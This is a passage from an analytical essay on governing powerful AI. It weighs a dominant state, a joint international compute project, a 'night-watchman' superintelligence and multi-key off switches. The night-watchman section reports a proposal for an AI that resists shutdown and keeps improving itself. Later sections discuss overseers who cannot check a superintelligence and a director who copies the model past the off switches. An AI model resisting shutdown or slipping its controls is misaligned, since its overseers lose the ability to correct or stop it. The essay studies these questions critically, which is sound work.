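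A rough calculation shows why the first of these matters. Suppose a plotter needs 200 officers, and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting the plot. The plot then has less than a 2 per cent chance of staying secret. If the plotter needs only five people because machines do the rest, that chance rises to 90 per cent. The figures are invented, but any plot is more likely to stay secret when fewer people are involved.

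Rapid AI progress would make it harder for institutions to respond. In the ECPS interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson warns that self-improving AI systems could compress decades of technical progress into a few years. If a legislature then took a year to pass a law, the technology would have changed completely since the debate began.

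Philosophers in the republican tradition would object to such an authority even if it behaved well. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies Philip Pettit's definition of freedom, under which a person is dominated if someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their life, even if that power is never used. A perfectly kind superintelligent ruler would therefore still dominate its subjects. The objection is also practical, because the ruler might stop being kind, and its subjects would then have no means of resisting.

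### Dominance by one state

The quickest way to a single authority is for one country to impose it. Bostrom points out that, under his hypothesis, it would in theory be enough for a superpower to become so dominant that it could force a solution on everyone else in an emergency. Convergence Analysis compares this with a proposal that the philosopher Bertrand Russell made shortly after Hiroshima. Russell wanted the United States to insist that every other country disarm, except those that joined it in a close military alliance. He thought this might require one or two brief wars.

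Foreigners would have no control over such a state, since they could not vote in its elections and its courts would have little obligation to protect them. Its citizens would be better protected at first, but their protection would also weaken if the government automated its army and civil service. Hundreds of people in a battalion may refuse an unlawful order, but a fleet of drones might be restrained only by the rules in its software, and the government would probably control who could change those rules.

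The dominant state might promise to use its power only in an emergency, but if it had disarmed all the other countries, nobody could punish it for breaking that promise. Rost recalls that the Roman Senate could appoint a dictator with full authority for six months to save the existing constitution, not change it. In 458 BC Cincinnatus took the office, won his war in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks the arrangement worked because a dictator still lived among people who could shame or punish him.

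### An international project

Several governments could instead jointly hold the most capable AI systems. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a proposal that extends the idea of deterrence by sabotage, would create an international organisation to gather most of the computing power for advanced AI into a few monitored facilities.

A related plan for Europe would begin with a coalition that any country could join. Its members would announce, in deliberately vague terms, what kinds of AI development they might act against, hoping to persuade reluctant governments that staying outside was self-defeating. But without the United States and China, the coalition would control few of the computers that matter, and European threats are unlikely to make either country join.

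For its first years, the multi-sovereign proposal would borrow its decision-making from the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries set up in 1952 so that France and Germany could not secretly prepare for another war. The Community's nine-member High Authority made most decisions by majority vote, and its decisions bound companies directly. A parliamentary assembly could dismiss it by a two-thirds majority, and a court could annul its decisions. The same arrangement for AI would let a majority of international officials halt an American project over the American government's objections. The Soviet Union rejected a similar loss of its veto in 1946.

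The proposal also leaves power with the members. Both the organisation and individual states could monitor AI development and halt dangerous work, first through shared off switches and, in extreme cases, by one state intervening alone. If a faction took over the organisation, member states could stop it, and the organisation could stop a member that tried to break away with a dangerous system. This arrangement is much closer to negarchy than Russell's plan is, but a state that intervened alone would be judging its own case, as it would under simple deterrence by sabotage.

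The Coal and Steel treaty ran for fifty years and had no clause on leaving. For AI, a legal right to leave would matter less than the location of the facilities, because only a country that hosted one could expel the staff and keep the chips. The 1946 plan to spread atomic plants among countries had the same weakness. Chips that stopped working without regular approval from other members would reduce the host's advantage.

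The Coal and Steel Community never came close to dominating its members, because it depended on them. In 1959, when unsold coal was piling up, the High Authority asked the member governments to approve emergency powers to limit production, and they refused. The Authority had no police and could do nothing about the refusal. An organisation that held most of the world's advanced computing would be far more independent. Its director could use the best AI available to plan, to persuade and eventually to replace the staff sent by member governments. Members could guard against this by letting the organisation keep the machines but requiring it to get their consent before using the most capable models for its own purposes.

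### An AI system as the enforcer

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes handing enforcement to an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with the narrow task of keeping the peace. In political philosophy, a "night-watchman state" is a minimal government that does little more than protect people from violence and theft. The leading AI powers, perhaps the United States and China under a treaty, would build the ASI. The plan assumes that developers have already learned how to make such a system pursue the goals they intend.

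The system would prevent invasions and large-scale bioterrorism and leave ordinary crime to governments. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the system would first warn that the attack would fail. If Russia went ahead, the system would destroy Russian weapons without hurting anyone. It would also block any rival superintelligence that might interfere with this work, and keep improving itself so that other AI could safely become more capable. It would resist attempts to shut it down unless they followed a procedure fixed in advance. Changing its duties or retiring it should require the agreement of the world's major powers.

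Each major power could thus veto changes to the system but not its day-to-day actions, and no country could leave. If the original duties contained a mistake that favoured one power, that power could block the correction for ever. The proposal concedes that China might demand an exception for military action against Taiwan. It cites the American Constitution as an encouraging precedent, because the framers reached agreement despite their dispute over the slave trade. But Americans ended slavery only after a civil war. If a night watchman had prevented that war, enslaved people would have had to wait until the slave states agreed to free them.

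A comment on the proposal also argues that banning war would change how governments bargain. They now bargain knowing that war is the last resort. Under a ban, bargains would depend on whatever else happens when talks fail, so the system's designers would have to settle in advance many disputes they hoped to leave until later.

Rost doubts that people could correct such a system. It might accept correction because of its values, but then people would be relying entirely on those values. Engineers might build barriers that hold however intelligent the system becomes, but nobody has shown how. Or the system might be too weak to resist, but then it might also be too weak to enforce the peace. He allows that a capable system might reason its way to accepting human control.

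Rost also argues that ordinary checks would fail together, because each requires overseers who can judge the system's performance for themselves. A legislature that oversees a central bank can compare inflation with the target, question the governor and appoint someone else. If the governor's answers are unclear, the other two checks still work. Legislators overseeing a superintelligence would depend on it, or on something like it, to explain what its actions had achieved and why it took them. They also could not be sure that dismissing it would work.

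In a variant of the proposal, an American system would watch most of the world and a Chinese system would watch the United States and its allies. Neither country would then have to trust the other's system to restrain it without having one of its own. Rost, too, thinks several systems with different goals might do better than one. The variant does not settle what happens if the American system moves to stop an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese system moves to stop the American system, which would put the two countries back in a standoff with faster weapons.

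### How many keys?

Supporters of a single authority can answer the republican objection by dividing control inside it. Members could hold separate keys, so that nobody could start a dangerous system alone. Calhoun's distinction between the power of acting and the power of preventing action applies here. Starting a system should take many keys and stopping it only a few, but if one key is enough to stop it, a single nervous or hostile member can block the whole project.

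Suppose five members each hold a key to an off switch. Each has a 60 per cent chance of recognising a real abuse of power and turning its key, and a 5 per cent chance of turning it by mistake over something harmless. If they judge independently, the results are as follows.

| Keys needed to halt the system | Chance of halting a real abuse | Chance of halting harmless work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 23% |
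| 2 | 91% | 2% |
| 3 | 68% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 8% | Almost zero |

Requiring two keys looks like a good compromise, while requiring all five, as a unanimous council would, gives almost no protection. But the figures in the table hold only if the members judge independently. If all five rely on the same AI-written summary of what the system is doing, they will all see the abuse or all miss it, and the chance of stopping it will be 60 per cent however many keys the rules require. Each member would therefore need its own inspectors and AI tools, preferably from different suppliers.

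Keys also have to control something physical. A director who could copy the model to a computer outside the facility would no longer need anyone's key, and an off switch protects members only while they can stop somebody from rewiring it. To be sure they could stop that, members would have to keep forces that the authority could not disable. But a great power able to stop an abuse could often stop legitimate enforcement too, so the more securely members can bind the authority, the less it resembles the single authority that Bostrom's argument seemed to require.

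### Does AI capability spread or concentrate?

Deudney's claim that conquest can no longer produce a world state assumes that the power to destroy stays widely spread. If one country's AI could find and disable everyone else's weapons, conquest would become possible again. Whether that happens depends partly on how quickly followers catch up with the leader in AI.

Developers trailing the leaders have so far caught up quickly. In late 2026 the best models that anyone could download, most of them Chinese, were only months behind the best American models on the market. Convergence Analysis expects AI to spread faster than nuclear weapons did, because people can copy or steal a trained model. The high cost of training limits who can build the first version of a powerful system, but others can use a copy without paying that cost.

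A lag of a few months is weaker evidence than it looks. It is measured between released models, and a laboratory may keep a better one for its own researchers. Followers also learn from the leader's published models, so they might fall further behind if the leader stopped releasing them. The same lag in months also leaves a follower further behind when progress is faster. The table shows how far behind a follower would be, measured in progress at the original pace, if it repeated the leader's progress after a fixed delay.

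| Pace of progress | Three months behind | Six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 3 months of progress | 6 months of progress |
| 4 times as fast | 1 year | 2 years |
| 10 times as fast | 2½ years | 5 years |

AI already does much of the engineering at leading laboratories, so progress has already sped up somewhat. It is unclear whether only the leader will benefit. If followers can buy or copy the same automated researchers, everyone speeds up and the lag in months may stay about the same. If the leader keeps its best systems to itself, it can use them to build the next ones while everyone else works with older tools, and the lag will grow.

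Even a large lead in software would not immediately give a country control of the world. The country would still have to build the sensors, missiles or drones for a disarming strike, and James Fearon doubts such a strike could succeed. A six-month lead might run out before the factories were ready. AI could shorten that time by designing and running the factories, but nobody has good grounds for saying by how much.

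### Few holders, many holders or one

Mutual restraint has its best chance if a few states have roughly equal AI. Each could threaten the others but none could safely subdue the rest, so Deudney's argument against a world state by conquest would hold. There would be few enough states for them to inspect one another, and a government that found a violation could respond with AI systems of its own. A single authority would have to persuade these states to give up their ability to respond, and it could offer them little beyond what verified limits could provide.

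If dangerous AI reaches millions of people, the case for central policing becomes much stronger. A treaty between Washington and Beijing would not stop somebody in a third country from using a stolen model to design a virus. Every government would have to police its own territory to a high standard, and Bostrom's argument for compelling any government that refuses would apply. States could still divide the work, with national police enforcing common rules and foreign inspectors checking the police. This would avoid a world ruler, but it might leave people under close surveillance at home. A treaty among governments does least to satisfy the half of Deudney's theory that concerns people's security from their own government.

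Better defences would reduce the need for such policing. Convergence Analysis describes a strategy of "defensive acceleration", in which governments fund vaccines, secure software and other protections so that they are ready before the weapons they are meant to stop. Companies have weak incentives to develop these protections on their own, and it is often hard to tell in advance whether an invention will help attackers or defenders. Where the strategy works, individuals can have powerful AI without being able to destroy a city.

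The same technology could produce both distributions, one after the other. Two or three countries might control the newest systems while anybody could download last year's. If today's best closed model could help a skilled person make a pandemic virus, governments would have until open models caught up to prepare. If that took six months, they could use the time to improve screening at companies that make DNA to order, which is a much smaller task than watching everyone on Earth.

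If one country or company pulls decisively ahead, hierarchy becomes possible again, and it may be the only order available. The leader could ban rival projects and enforce the ban. Whether that made anyone safe would depend on the leader's intentions, on who came to power next, and on whether the AI did what its owners wanted. Other states could insist on shared keys or inspections only while the lead was still small, when the leader needed foreign chips, staff and markets and had reason to fear sabotage. But at that stage, both the leader and its rivals might doubt that the lead would become decisive.
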